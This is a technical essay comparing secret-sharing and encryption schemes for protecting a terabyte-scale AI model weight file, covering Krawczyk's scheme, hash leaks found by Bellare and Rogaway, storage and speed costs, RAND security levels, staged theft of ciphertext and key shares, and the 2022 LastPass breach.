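Holders 2, 4 and 5 recover the key by computing 12·8 + 8·7 + 7·9 = 215, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 13. The dispersal formulas turn their first entries, 3, 11 and 10, into 12, 1 and 7. Subtracting the powers of the key, 7, 10 and 5, modulo 13 gives back 5, 4 and 2. Holder 4's key share happens to equal the key, but holder 4 cannot know that.

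Encryption also removes the repetitions that plain dispersal left visible. The two groups 5, 4, 2 become 12, 1, 7 and 11, 7, 10. (Holder 5's two 10s are a coincidence.)

### The size of a share

Each share has a length of

|W|/t + |K|,

which is 667 GB plus 32 bytes in the running example. The first term is the size of a plain fragment, and the second does not grow with the file. All five key shares together add only 160 bytes to the fragments. For Krawczyk's example of a database on five servers, the scheme needs 66% more storage than the database itself, compared with 400% more for Shamir's.

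The amount of random data the dealer needs falls even further, from 4 TB for whole-file sharing to 96 bytes. The key takes 32 of those bytes, and the two coefficients for each key byte take the other 64.

Delivery becomes easier too, because only the key shares have to travel privately. The dealer can send the fragments over an ordinary network connection and hand over the key shares on five smart cards. Krawczyk warned that an insecure channel for the key shares compromises the whole scheme. An eavesdropper who intercepts three key shares along with the fragments can reconstruct the file.

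### Why two holders learn nothing useful

Krawczyk proved secrecy by reduction, showing that anyone who could break the scheme could also break the cipher. He assumed that the cipher passes the same test he set for secret sharing, meaning that no efficient program can tell which of two known files a ciphertext contains.

Suppose somebody has a program that breaks the scheme. Given two holders' shares, it identifies which of two known weight files the dealer shared, and it is right 60% of the time. A codebreaker can use this program to attack the cipher. He receives a ciphertext E of one of the two files, made under an unknown key, and disperses it into fragments, which requires no key. He can't compute genuine key shares, so he draws two random numbers of the right length instead. He then runs the program on two fragments and the two fake key shares and uses its output as his guess.

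The program is still right 60% of the time when given the fakes, because any two Shamir shares of a key are uniformly random numbers whatever the key is, so its input looks just like the input from two real holders. The codebreaker is therefore also right 60% of the time, which breaks the cipher. If nobody can break the cipher, the program cannot exist.

The codebreaker has done very little work beyond running the program. Krawczyk considered this important in practice because it means the scheme is about as hard to break as the dealer's cipher. His example was DES, the standard cipher of the time, whose security rested on experience rather than proof. He also stated that the scheme withstands an attacker who chooses the second holder after seeing the first one's share.

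The proof requires only weak security from the cipher because each key encrypts only one file. An owner who shares a new version of the model should therefore generate a new key. Krawczyk also noted that anyone who recovers a reused key can decrypt everything encrypted with it.

### The whole ciphertext does not help the attacker

The codebreaker in the proof starts with all of E, so he could feed the program the entire ciphertext instead of two fragments, along with the two fake key shares, and the argument would still hold. An attacker who has the complete ciphertext and two of the five key shares therefore still cannot feasibly learn anything about the weights. Krawczyk informally explains the proof by noting that the fragments reveal no more than E itself does and the key shares reveal nothing about K, which supports the same conclusion.

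Bellare and Rogaway later proved secrecy for versions of the scheme that also detect altered shares. Their theorems allow any method of dispersal, even giving every holder a full copy of the ciphertext, so they cover the same attacker.

In the small example, the key shares of holders 1 and 2 are again 11 and 8, which fit every possible key. A thief who also has all nine numbers of the ciphertext could try every key and see which one gives a sensible file, but only because the toy cipher has just thirteen keys.

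Secrecy therefore depends on the cipher and the key shares, and the proof would still hold if the owner kept the ciphertext in one place, as in key sharing. Dispersing the ciphertext mainly improves availability, since the file does not depend on a central store. It also means an attacker has to collect fragments as well as key shares.

This second obstacle exists only if the holders store their fragments and key shares separately. If each holder keeps both on one disk, whoever takes over three disks gets three of each. Even with separate storage, a thief who has the key may not need a third fragment. Many ciphers, like the toy one, add a stream of key-dependent numbers to the file. The thief can calculate this stream, disperse it and subtract the result from a stolen fragment. For holder 1's first entry, the stream numbers 7, 10 and 5 add up to 22, or 9 modulo 13. Subtracting 9 from the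 stolen entry, 7, gives 11 modulo 13, which is the entry holder 1 would have had without encryption. A thief with the key and two fragments can therefore get two fragments of the plain weight file, which can be enough to work out most of the file if it is uncompressed.

### Groups other than "any three of five"

An owner may want a rule that is not a simple threshold, such as one that requires a particular holder's consent. Krawczyk left open how far his scheme could be extended to such rules. Perfect sharing schemes for arbitrary groups already existed and could handle the key, but a matching way to disperse the ciphertext was missing.

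Béguin and Cresti (1995), in *General Short Computational Secret Sharing Schemes*, code the ciphertext into many small fragments and give some holders more fragments than others, so that every permitted group has enough to rebuild it. They also proved that in any permitted group of k holders, at least one must store |W|/k or more.

Their example has six holders and three permitted groups: holders 1 and 2; holders 2, 3 and 4; and holders 2, 5 and 6. For a 2 TB ciphertext, their simplest method gives half to each of holders 1 and 2 and a third to each of the others, for a total of 4.67 TB. A second method keeps the largest fragment at half the ciphertext but reduces the total to 4 TB. The third gives holder 2 the entire ciphertext and the others only their key shares, which reduces the total to 2 TB. This doesn't reduce availability, because every permitted group includes holder 2. It doesn't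 weaken secrecy either, because only a permitted group can recover the key from its shares.

Capocelli and colleagues found that some rules require 50% longer shares, but this also matters little here because it adds only 16 bytes to a 32-byte key share.

### Catching altered shares

As with plain dispersal, a single dishonest holder can ruin the recovery. If holder 4 reports a key share of 8 instead of 7, holders 2, 4 and 5 calculate a key of 2, and the whole file decrypts to nonsense. They would know something was wrong but not who was responsible. With two liars among the five holders, only one of the ten possible groups of three is honest, and the owner would have to find it by trial and error. If recovery takes ten of twenty holders, there are 184,756 possible groups.

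A robust scheme recovers the secret even when some shares are false. Krawczyk's scheme tolerates liars as long as there are too few of them to meet the threshold and recover the file themselves, and enough honest holders remain to meet it. With five holders and a threshold of three, up to two can lie. The promise to the owner also changes slightly, since any group that includes three honest holders can recover the file, but a group of three cannot if one of them is lying.

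Krawczyk first considered having the dealer digitally sign every fragment and key share. This works, but whoever recovers the file has to know who the dealer was and have a trustworthy copy of the dealer's verification key. The signatures also need time stamps so that a holder cannot pass off an old share as current.

Krawczyk preferred his own method, which needs no keys and which he also patented (Krawczyk, 1996, *Distributed fingerprints for information integrity verification*). It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same value. The dealer hashes a document, encodes the hash with an error-correcting code and stores the pieces in different places. To check the document later, the owner recovers the original hash from the pieces and compares it with a new hash of the document. An attacker who can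 read every piece still has to alter most of them to get a false document accepted.

In the robust version of the secret-sharing scheme, the documents are the holders' shares. The dealer hashes each holder's key share and fragment together and spreads each of the five hashes among all five holders. For the scheme to tolerate two holders who return false data, every holder needs a full copy of all five hashes, because no shorter code can correct two errors in five pieces. At 32 bytes per hash, this adds 160 bytes to each share. During recovery, the owner takes the majority version of each hash, discards every share that does not match its hash and rebuilds the file from the rest.

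Checking hashes cannot reveal a dishonest dealer, because a saboteur on the machine that makes the shares could produce five inconsistent shares that each match their hash. Krawczyk listed space-efficient protection against such dealers as an open question. An owner who shares their own file can avoid the problem by testing recovery with several sets of three shares before deleting the original.

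### The hashes can give the secret away

Krawczyk proved the basic scheme secure but gave no proof for the robust version. Bellare and Rogaway observed in 2007 that storage systems and commercial products had nevertheless come to rely on protocols of this kind. When they tried to prove the robust version secure, they found that Krawczyk's condition on the cipher was not enough.

Their counterexample uses a one-time pad, a cipher that adds a random key to a message of the same length. A one-time pad is perfectly secret, so it meets the condition. But anyone who knows both the message and the ciphertext can subtract the message from the ciphertext to get the key.

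This example of the attack uses small numbers in place of 128-bit ones, with arithmetic modulo 13. The file is the number 5, and the thief knows that it is either 5 or 9. The dealer shares it among three holders with a threshold of two. The key is 7, so the ciphertext is 5 + 7 = 12, and each holder gets a copy. The key shares lie on the line 7 + 4x, so holders 1, 2 and 3 get 11, 2 and 6. The thief breaks into holder 1 and finds the ciphertext 12, the key share 11 and the hash of holder 2's key share and ciphertext.

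If the file is 5, the key must be 12 − 5 = 7, and the line that starts at 7 and passes through holder 1's share of 11 gives holder 2 a share of 15, or 2 modulo 13. If the file is 9, the key must be 3, and the line through 3 and 11 gives holder 2 a share of 19, or 6 modulo 13. The thief hashes each candidate share together with the ciphertext and sees that the first matches. One stolen share has therefore revealed the secret, although the scheme should require two. With numbers this small, the thief could instead have hashed all thirteen possible shares, but the line method works just as well for 128-bit numbers, where trying every share is impossible.

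The patent described fingerprinting as a method that involves no secrecy. The lack of secrecy is harmless when the document is a program that anyone may read. Here the documents are secret shares, and a thief can use the hash of someone else's share to check a guess about it.

Ordinary ciphers escape the attack because knowing a file and its ciphertext does not reveal the key. Bellare and Rogaway added this as a second requirement: nobody should feasibly be able to find the key from one known file and its ciphertext. For a threshold scheme that meets both requirements, they proved the following limit on an attacker with fewer shares than the threshold:

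advantage ≤ A₁ + 2qn·A₂ + (2q + n²)/2ʰ.

The advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. A₁ is the best advantage in telling two ciphertexts apart, A₂ is the chance of finding the key, q is the number of hashes the attacker computes, n is the number of holders and h is the length of a hash in bits. The middle term accounts for the leak through the hashes. A thief who has two key shares and hashes the correct value of a third has enough shares to calculate the key, so guessing that share correctly amounts to finding the key.

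The limit remains tiny for realistic numbers. One example has five holders, 256-bit hashes and an attacker who can compute 2⁸⁰ hashes and try 2⁸⁰ keys, which is far beyond what anyone can do today. If trying keys is the best way to find the right one, the middle term is around 10⁻²⁸ and the last is much smaller.

This result assumes that the hash function produces truly random values, a common idealisation that no real function fully satisfies. Bellare and Rogaway also showed that neither requirement on the cipher can be dropped in general. They conceded that a one-time pad would defeat the scheme's purpose, since the key would be as long as the file, and they could not settle whether the second requirement matters when the file is much longer than the key. They had in mind file systems that might use a one-time pad for very short files and another cipher for long ones. The owner of a 2 TB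 weight file has no reason to mix ciphers this way and can meet both requirements with any standard cipher.

Their repair replaces each hash with a commitment, a short value that ties the dealer to some data without revealing anything about it. A commitment works roughly like a hash of the share together with a fresh random number that only that share's holder receives. In the example, the thief could still calculate the candidates 2 and 6 but could not test either without holder 2's random number. The repaired scheme needs only Krawczyk's original condition on the cipher, does not treat hashes as random, and works for any choice of permitted groups. It adds only one random value per share, so a new system has little reason to use the original version.

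Giuliari and Wüst (2026), in *Physalia*, describe a storage system that uses signatures in a way that avoids most of Krawczyk's objections. The dealer creates a new signing key for each file, signs all the shares, attaches the verification key to each share and then deletes the signing key. Whoever recovers the file accepts the verification key that appears on at least t shares. Since there are fewer than t liars, they cannot get a key of their own accepted. The added data stay the same size however many holders there are, and with three of five the method again tolerates two liars. Each signature is stored only with its own share, so a thief who breaks into one holder finds nothing that could confirm a guess about another holder's share.

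### Shortening the shares by a few more bytes

Krawczyk's shares are slightly longer than they need to be, because every holder's key share is as long as the whole key. *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* reduces the share size from |W|/t + |K| to

(|W| + |K|)/t.

Aureliano and colleagues achieve this by using the first t − 1 blocks of the ciphertext, each as long as the key, in place of random coefficients when they share the key. A good cipher's output looks random, so these blocks can hide the key as random coefficients would. Whoever recovers the key from three shares also recovers the coefficients, which are the first part of the ciphertext, so the dealer only has to disperse the rest.

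In the paper's two-of-three example, with a 1,024-bit secret and a 256-bit key, each share shrinks to 768 bits in Krawczyk's scheme and 640 bits in the new one. That difference matters for a secret this small, but for the 2 TB weight file the new scheme saves only about 21 bytes per 667 GB share, or 107 bytes across all five holders.

Aureliano and colleagues argue that no scheme of this kind can do better, because three shares must together contain both the ciphertext and the key, and neither can be compressed. Their proof of secrecy is less convincing, because it replaces the ciphertext blocks with random numbers, although these blocks depend on the key they are supposed to hide. If the cipher is again a one-time pad, with a secret as long as the key and a threshold of two, the first holder's share is the key plus the ciphertext, and the ciphertext is the key plus the secret. In the byte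 arithmetic that computers use for sharing, adding the same number twice cancels it out, so the first holder receives the secret itself. Standard ciphers have no such simple relationship between key and ciphertext, but the proof would have to assume this explicitly.

The scheme also does not protect against a thief who has the whole ciphertext and one share. In the small example, the ciphertext starts with 12 and 1, so the dealer would share the key 7 with the parabola 7 + 12x + x². Holder 2's share is 35, or 9 modulo 13. A thief who has copied the ciphertext from the dealer's disk can recover the key from this share alone, since 9 − 24 − 4 = −19, which is 7 modulo 13. The paper's theorem still holds, because it covers only attackers who have nothing but their t − 1 shares. In Krawczyk's scheme, the coefficients are independent random numbers that the dealer destroys, so the same thief would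 need three key shares, and for a weight file that protection matters far more than a difference of 107 bytes.

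## What does each approach cost for terabytes, and which is used?

Krawczyk's scheme and key sharing both split a 32-byte key among the holders. They differ in where the ciphertext goes, which affects how much the owner has to store and how quickly the file can come back. For the 2 TB file and five holders, the four arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Total storage | Each holder keeps | Random data | Fetched to recover | Holders that may be lost |
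|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-file sharing | 10 TB | 2 TB | 4 TB | 6 TB | 2 |
| Key sharing | 2 TB + 160 bytes | 32 bytes | 96 bytes | 2 TB + 96 bytes | 2, but not the central store |
| Information dispersal | 3.33 TB | 667 GB | none | 2 TB | 2 |
| Krawczyk's scheme | 3.33 TB + 160 bytes | 667 GB + 32 bytes | 96 bytes | 2 TB + 96 bytes | 2 |

The figure for key sharing includes only one copy of the ciphertext. If the ciphertext must survive the loss of any two stores, the owner needs three full copies, or 6 TB. Cloud providers normally add some redundancy. *Efficiently Combining Confidentiality and Availability in Distributed Storage Systems* (Shor, 2018) lists Microsoft's Azure and the open-source systems Ceph and HDFS among those that use erasure codes, the family of methods that includes Rabin's dispersal. This redundancy protects the ciphertext from failed disks, but not from an outage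 of the whole service or the provider going out of business.

Recovery under whole-file sharing takes 6 TB of traffic because three holders each send a share as large as the 2 TB file. The other schemes send 2 TB in total. A 10-gigabit connection carries at most 1.25 GB per second, so the machine that rebuilds the file would need 80 minutes to receive 6 TB and 27 minutes to receive 2 TB. If the senders' connections are the bottleneck, whole-file sharing and key sharing both take 27 minutes, since each sender has 2 TB to send. Dispersal and Krawczyk's scheme take 9 minutes, because three holders send 667 GB each at the same time.

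### Loading weights often and saving checkpoints daily

These differences hardly matter for a retired model that nobody expects to run again, but a developer who loads the weights from storage ten times a day would move 60 TB a day with whole-file sharing and 20 TB with the other arrangements.

Encryption can reduce the data fetched per load much further. Neither key sharing nor Krawczyk's scheme relies on hiding the ciphertext, so the owner can keep a copy of it next to the servers and fetch only three key shares, 96 bytes in total, for each later load. With whole-file sharing, the owner could keep two shares next to the servers and fetch only the third, which is 2 TB, but an attacker who broke into that site would then need only one more share.

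Storage adds up faster during training, when developers regularly save checkpoints (copies of the current weights). If a developer saves one 2 TB checkpoint a day and keeps them all for 30 days, whole-file sharing needs 300 TB, dispersal and Krawczyk's scheme need 100 TB, and key sharing needs 60 TB. Sending each day's data over one 10-gigabit connection takes about 2 hours 13 minutes for whole-file sharing, 44 minutes for dispersal and Krawczyk's scheme, and 27 minutes for key sharing. Checkpoints for resuming training also contain the optimiser's running averages and can be several times larger, but the ratios between the approaches stay the same.

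Whole-file sharing also needs 4 TB of new random data every day. On a server with an Intel Xeon processor, Shor measured 1.15 MB per second from Linux's source of true random data and 54.82 MB per second from the processor's own generator. At these speeds, generating the random data for one checkpoint would take 40 days with Linux's source or 20 hours with the processor's. A pseudorandom generator based on the AES cipher produced 3,380 MB per second and would finish in 20 minutes, but secrecy would then be only computational.

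The owner of a single archive can wait 20 hours for the random data or use several machines, so Shor's conclusion that slow random data rules out information-theoretic security in real systems is too strong for that case. One machine would barely keep up with daily checkpoints, though. A strict reader might also object that the processor's generator is only seeded with thermal noise, so some of its output may not be truly random.

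### Measured speeds

Subbiah and Blough (*An Approach for Fault Tolerant and Secure Data Storage*, 2005) timed Shamir's scheme and AES on 8 KB blocks. They ran the tests in memory on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, so the times exclude disk and network delays.

In 2011, Resch and Plank tested complete writes on production hardware from the storage company Cleversafe. One or two clients wrote to eight servers, and the clients' processors were the bottleneck. The control split the data into eight pieces and needed all eight to recover it. They also tested Rabin's dispersal and two settings of their own method, AONT-RS, which encrypts and hashes the data before dispersing it.

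Shor processed 512 objects of 4 MB each with a single thread on the Xeon, again in memory. The last column below shows how long a 2 TB file would take at each speed.

| Test | Method | MB per second | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subbiah and Blough, 2005 | Shamir's scheme, three of five | 1.7 | 14 days |
| Subbiah and Blough, 2005 | AES with a 256-bit key | 29 | 19 hours |
| Resch and Plank, 2011 | Control | 214 | 2.6 hours |
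| Resch and Plank, 2011 | Rabin's dispersal | 119 | 4.7 hours |
| Resch and Plank, 2011 | AONT-RS, fast setting | 109 | 5.1 hours |
| Resch and Plank, 2011 | AONT-RS, secure setting | 71 | 7.8 hours |
| Shor, 2018 | AES with a 256-bit key | 3,380 | 10 minutes |
| Shor, 2018 | AES and erasure coding | 2,160 | 15 minutes |
| Shor, 2018 | AONT-RS | about 650 | 51 minutes |

The 2005 and 2011 speeds are out of date, and even the 2018 speeds are probably low for a current server. The three tests measured different things, so only comparisons within a test are reliable. Still, AES was more than a hundred times faster in 2018 than in 2005, partly because processors had gained special instructions for it. One processor core could encrypt data faster than a 10-gigabit connection could carry it.

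Shor's combination of AES and erasure coding accounts for nearly all the computation in Krawczyk's scheme, since sharing a 32-byte key takes almost no time. The erasure coding added two spare pieces, as in the running example. AONT-RS was slower because it also had to hash all the data, and the processor had no special instructions for the hash function.

Shamir's scheme is slower than dispersal because it requires more arithmetic. Resch and Plank noted that its time per byte grows with the threshold multiplied by the number of holders, so ten-of-fifteen sharing takes ten times as long as three-of-five. By this measure, the running example needs 15 steps per byte. Dispersal needs 5, because each calculation covers three bytes at once, or 2 with a systematic code. Resch and Plank left Shamir's scheme out of their production test and considered it unsuitable for bulk data where speed or cost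 matters.

Faster arithmetic would not reduce the larger burden of moving the data. Shor also tested secure RAID, a ramp scheme designed to need less calculation. With eight data pieces, it encoded 1,890 MB per second, only 12% less than AES with erasure coding. On a local network with sixteen data pieces, it was still about 10% slower, roughly in line with the extra data it had to store. When Shor spread the pieces over Amazon data centres around the world, the network became the main limit on speed, and the schemes wrote at about the same speed once there were eight or more data pieces. All of these schemes sent similar amounts of data, so the result is of little use for judging whole-file sharing, which sends three times as much as Krawczyk's scheme.

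### Perfect secrecy with faster arithmetic

Subbiah and Blough wanted perfect secrecy for ordinary data because anyone who obtains an encryption key can read everything encrypted with it. They also wanted protection against dishonest clients and servers. The usual solution was Feldman's scheme, which publishes values that let the servers check each share, but it took at least 0.73 seconds for an 8 KB block. At that speed, a 2 TB file would take more than five years.

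Secret sharing can also use XOR, which adds bits without carrying. To make five shares, the dealer draws four random strings as long as the file and calculates the fifth so that all five add up to the file. Splitting took 0.33 milliseconds per block, compared with 5 milliseconds for three-of-five Shamir sharing, and recovery took 0.035 milliseconds. However, recovery requires all five shares, so the owner has to store copies of each one in case a server fails.

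A method by Ito, Saito and Nishizeki lets any three of five holders recover the file, like the padlocks in the first section. The dealer makes ten XOR shares, one for each pair of holders, and gives each holder the six shares for pairs that don't include them. At the speed Subbiah and Blough measured for ten shares, this would be nearly seven times faster than Shamir's scheme. But each holder would have to store 12 TB, for a total of 60 TB. The dealer would need 18 TB of random data, and recovery would require 20 TB of traffic.

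Detecting false shares takes even more storage, because the owner has to read each share from several servers and take the majority version. In one of Subbiah and Blough's examples, the system tolerates two servers that leak their data, two that leak it and also return false shares, and two that crash. It needs either 45 servers that each store as much as the original file, or 21 servers that each store fifteen times as much. They preferred the second design because storage is cheap. For a 2 TB file, the second design would use 630 TB and the first 90 TB.

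### What owners do with large files

Owners of large files usually encrypt them and manage the keys separately. Shor wrote in 2018 that secret sharing was used only for long-term archives of rarely read data and for small items such as encryption keys.

Commercial systems split large files into fragments of scrambled data. Resch and Plank described an AONT-RS installation for the Museum of Broadcast Communications, which holds 100,000 hours of historic television and radio. The installation spreads sixteen pieces over eight sites in the United States, and any ten pieces can rebuild the data. It uses 64 TB to store 40 TB of content. Shamir's scheme with sixteen holders would need 640 TB for the same content.

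For model weights, RAND's 2024 study describes five security levels. Each level keeps the measures of the levels below it and adds new ones:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures for stored weights and keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | At least 256-bit encryption, with all keys in a key management system |
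| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central storage locations, and approval by several people for every full copy |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Physically isolated storage, and a key that never leaves a protected part of the processor |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or special hardware that never releases the weights, and no way to replace a lost key |

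These levels are recommendations, so they don't show what any laboratory does with its keys. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes developers' security commitments as voluntary and their approaches as inconsistent. One compliance system it proposes would base its requirements on standards, "if developed", from NIST, the US standards agency. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 2024 levels for weights. It contrasts weights, which a developer can centralise on secured servers, with research ideas, which spread through code, documents and conversations.

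None of RAND's measures for stored weights uses secret sharing, either for the whole weight file or for its key. The closest is the level 3 rule that several people, including a senior executive, must approve every full copy. An approval rule depends on the system that enforces it. RAND warns of similar weaknesses in the approval of code changes, where an attacker might use a feature that forces a change through or reach the files by another route. Under key sharing, someone who gets around the storage system's controls finds only ciphertext. However, approval rules can allow a fixed number of copies and record each one, while key shares cannot limit how often somebody uses a key once a quorum has rebuilt it.

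RAND's preference for central storage also makes it difficult to spread terabytes among outside holders. At level 4, RAND suggests that hardware should limit the data leaving the protected site over all its connections to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year, which is 100 GB for a 2 TB file. At that rate, one 667 GB fragment would take nearly seven years to leave the site and one full-size Shamir share would take twenty, so the owner would have to carry them out on disks. Key shares are so small that the limit would not affect them.

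Read literally, however, level 4 also rules out key shares, because the key must stay inside the processor that generated it. Level 5 also prohibits any other way of retrieving a key, and RAND accepts that losing the key means losing the data permanently. This gives an attacker fewer ways to reach the key, but it removes the protection against key loss that a threshold scheme provides.

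## What does an attacker gain by stealing the stored data first and a quorum later?

Splitting a key among five holders gives an attacker five targets, but the attacker must steal shares from three of them to recover the key. How much protection this adds depends on what the attacker has already copied, which differs between the four arrangements. The comparison below covers the case where the owner never changes a share or a key and nobody breaks the cipher.

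Smith, Tabassum and colleagues (2024) discuss "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks in *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard*. In these attacks, someone steals encrypted data today in the hope of reading it years later. They were mainly worried that ciphers would fail in the meantime, but an attacker who obtains three key shares can read the data even if the cipher holds.

The table traces the attack on the 2 TB file. In its last two rows, the piece stolen first comes from one of the compromised holders.

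| Arrangement | Stolen first | What this reveals | With two holders compromised | With three holders compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sharing | The 2 TB ciphertext | The file's length | Nothing more | The whole file |
| Krawczyk's scheme | At least three fragments of the ciphertext | The file's length | Nothing more | The whole file |
| Whole-file sharing | One 2 TB share | The file's length | Nothing more | The whole file |
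| Information dispersal | One 667 GB fragment | A third of the information, enough to recognise a known file | Two thirds of the information, often enough to work out much of an uncompressed file | The whole file |

Against an attacker without a quorum, whole-file sharing provides perfect secrecy, while key sharing and Krawczyk's scheme provide computational secrecy. Plain dispersal leaks information about the file long before the attacker has a quorum, so the rest of the comparison leaves it out.

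### One early theft leaves only the key shares

With key sharing, an attacker needs both the ciphertext from the store and a quorum of key shares from the holders. Once the attacker has copied the ciphertext, any three key shares, 96 bytes in all, will decrypt that copy, whether the attacker obtains them next week or in twenty years. The laboratory may delete its own ciphertext, move it to an isolated network or dismiss the contractor who leaked it, but none of this affects the attacker's copy.

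Deleting the ciphertext can even make matters worse. The owner can no longer use the shares to recover the model, so the holders may conclude that they are worthless and guard them less carefully. But the thief can still use those shares to decrypt the stolen copy.

Krawczyk's proof implies that two key shares and the whole ciphertext together reveal nothing. However, the attacker can collect shares slowly, moving from one holder to another without controlling a quorum at any one moment. Cryptographers call this attacker a mobile adversary. Smith and colleagues point out that, given enough time, a mobile adversary may steal enough shares to reach the threshold.

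Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing its share to the attacker in any given year. The chance that the attacker gets at least three of the five shares within one year is about 0.12%, or 1 in 860. After ten years, each holder has a 40% chance of having lost its share, and the attacker has a 32% chance of having at least three. If the attacker had to take all three within the same calendar year, the chance over the decade would be only about 1%, so most of the danger comes from old shares that remain valid.

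### Fragments are a barrier only if somebody else keeps them

In Krawczyk's scheme, the attacker also needs three fragments of the ciphertext, but this is not a separate barrier if each holder keeps a fragment and a key share on the same system. Stealing the fragments first then only makes the last stage quicker, because the attacker has to take 96 bytes of key shares instead of 2 TB.

It is different if five storage companies keep the fragments and five unrelated people keep the key shares. The attacker then has to compromise three of the companies and three of the people. The next table compares the arrangements, again with an independent 5% chance per year for every holder and every store:

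| Arrangement | What the attacker has to compromise | Chance within a year | Chance within a year if the attacker already has the ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krawczyk's scheme, fragments and key shares together | Three holders | 1 in 860 | 1 in 860 |
| Key sharing | The store and three holders | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 860 |
| Krawczyk's scheme, fragments and key shares apart | Three storage companies and three holders | 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 860 |

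By this measure, keeping the whole ciphertext in one store run by someone other than the key holders is safer than dispersing it among them. An ordinary cloud account may well be easier to steal from than a key holder. But even if the store were certain to leak, the risk with key sharing would be only 1 in 860, no worse than with Krawczyk's scheme when both pieces are kept in the same place.

The chance of 1 in 750,000 is for a file that the owner compressed before encrypting it. For an uncompressed file, the key and two fragments may be enough to work out most of the model, which would raise the chance to 1 in 38,000.

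The extra protection disappears entirely once the ciphertext leaks, as the last column shows. The owner can't rely on that protection for decades, because an attacker can collect fragments gradually too.

### Stolen file shares count towards the quorum

Whole-file sharing leaves no ciphertext in a single place for an attacker to steal. A careless contractor at one data centre can leak at most one share, and neither that share nor a second one will ever reveal anything about the weights.

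However, the stolen share brings the attacker closer to a quorum. An attacker who has one of the five shares needs only two of the remaining four, which raises the chance of reaching a quorum within a year from 1 in 860 to 1 in 71. With two shares, the attacker needs only one of the remaining three, and the chance is 1 in 7. In key sharing, an attacker who has stolen the ciphertext still needs three key shares.

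Stealing key shares early brings the attacker closer in the same way. But in whole-file sharing, the bulky data is itself split into the shares, so an administrator who backs up a 2 TB share to a second data centre, or sends an old disk for disposal without erasing it, puts a share at risk. A holder of a key share can leave it in a safe and never copy it.

With any of these arrangements, an attacker who compromises three holders gets the file. Any three holders must be able to recover it from their shares, together with the ciphertext if there is one, so an attacker with the same data can recover it too. Perfect secrecy does not prevent this, because it protects only against groups smaller than the threshold.

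### Carrying out terabytes or 96 bytes

RAND argued that the size of the largest models makes it easier to detect or prevent unauthorised copying. This applies equally to a ciphertext and to shares of the whole file, since an attacker needs hours or days to send them over a network:

| What the attacker takes | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 667 GB fragment | 1.5 hours | 15 hours | 6 days |
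| The 2 TB ciphertext, or one file share | 4.4 hours | 44 hours | 19 days |
| Three file shares, 6 TB | 13.3 hours | 5.6 days | 56 days |

An attacker who wants to avoid attention may choose one of the slower speeds and hide the transfer in ordinary traffic. The attacker can also copy three file shares from three data centres at the same time, which cuts the 13.3 hours back to 4.4 but gives three separate security teams a chance to notice.

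A thief can't compress a ciphertext or a file share before sending it out, because both look like random data. Someone who breaks into a machine with readable weights could first compress them to 4 bits each, or about 610 GB for Mistral Large 4, and send them in under an hour and a half at 1 Gbit/s.

Three key shares total 96 bytes and take less than a ten-thousandth of a second to transfer, even at the slowest speed in the table. No traffic monitor would detect a transfer that small. A holder could also write a 32-byte share on paper as 64 letters and digits and carry it away.

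With key sharing, the only large transfer is therefore the theft of the ciphertext, which may happen years before the attacker approaches any holder. If the owner misses it, there will be no other large transfer to detect. With whole-file sharing, the attacker has to move 2 TB from each of three holders, so the owner has a chance to detect every theft, including the last. This advantage applies only against thieves who use the network, because a bribed administrator can take a 2 TB share home on a pocket-sized drive.

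### A ciphertext lets the attacker check guesses

A stolen ciphertext also lets the attacker test a guessed key. The attacker decrypts the first few dozen bytes with that key and checks whether they look like the usual list of layers. The test takes no longer for a 2 TB file than for a small one.

This is harmless if the key consists of 256 truly random bits, even if the attacker also has two key shares. But suppose the owner derived the key from a password of eight random lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such passwords, and at a million guesses per second the attacker could try them all in 58 hours. Sharing the key among five people would not slow this down, because the attacker would not need any shares.

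Two shares of the whole file provide no such test, because they fit every possible file equally well. An attacker who guesses a third share and gets a plausible model has no reason to think the model is the owner's.

This advantage depends on how the dealer obtained the random coefficients. If they came from a pseudorandom generator, an attacker with one stolen share can guess the seed, calculate both coefficients for every byte and subtract their contribution from the share. If the result looks like a weight file, the guess was right. A dealer who uses a predictable seed therefore lets any holder recover the whole file alone.

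### LastPass: an encrypted key first, the means to open it later

A theft at LastPass in 2022 closely followed the two-stage pattern. LastPass sells a password manager, which stores each customer's passwords in an encrypted file called a vault. The company kept backups of these vaults in Amazon's cloud storage. In December 2022, its chief executive reported that an attacker had used information from an earlier break-in to target another employee, obtain the storage keys and copy the backups (Toubba, 2022, *Notice of Security Incident*).

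According to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the attacker needed both an access key for the cloud storage and the key that encrypted the backups to read them. LastPass had encrypted this backup key and stored it with its source code. Four senior employees each kept a copy of the decryption key in their own work vault.

In August 2022 the attacker broke into a developer's laptop and copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories, which contained the encrypted backup key. LastPass changed the access keys between 16 and 18 August. It considered the backup key safe because the attacker had only the encrypted version and the means of decrypting it were elsewhere.

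But the attacker had meanwhile broken into the home computer of one of the four senior employees through a known flaw in the employee's personal media software. Malware recorded the employee's master password. On 20 August, two days after LastPass had finished changing the access keys, the attacker exported the contents of the employee's work vault. The attacker now had the access key and could decrypt the backup key stolen earlier.

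The encrypted backup key was like a stolen ciphertext in key sharing. It was useless on its own, so the company left it unchanged, but it became valuable once the attacker found the missing key. The stolen keys also worked on newer data. OIPC (2023), a decision by Alberta's privacy regulator, quotes LastPass as saying that the attacker copied five parts of the database dated from 20 August to 16 September. An owner who encrypts successive versions of a model with one key runs the same risk, because a thief who has that key could also decrypt stolen copies of future versions.

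LastPass did not use a threshold scheme for the decryption key. Any one of four employees could supply it, so each additional holder made theft easier. If each employee had a 5% chance of being compromised, the attacker would have about a 1 in 5 chance of getting the key. Requiring three of the four employees would reduce that chance to about 1 in 2,000.

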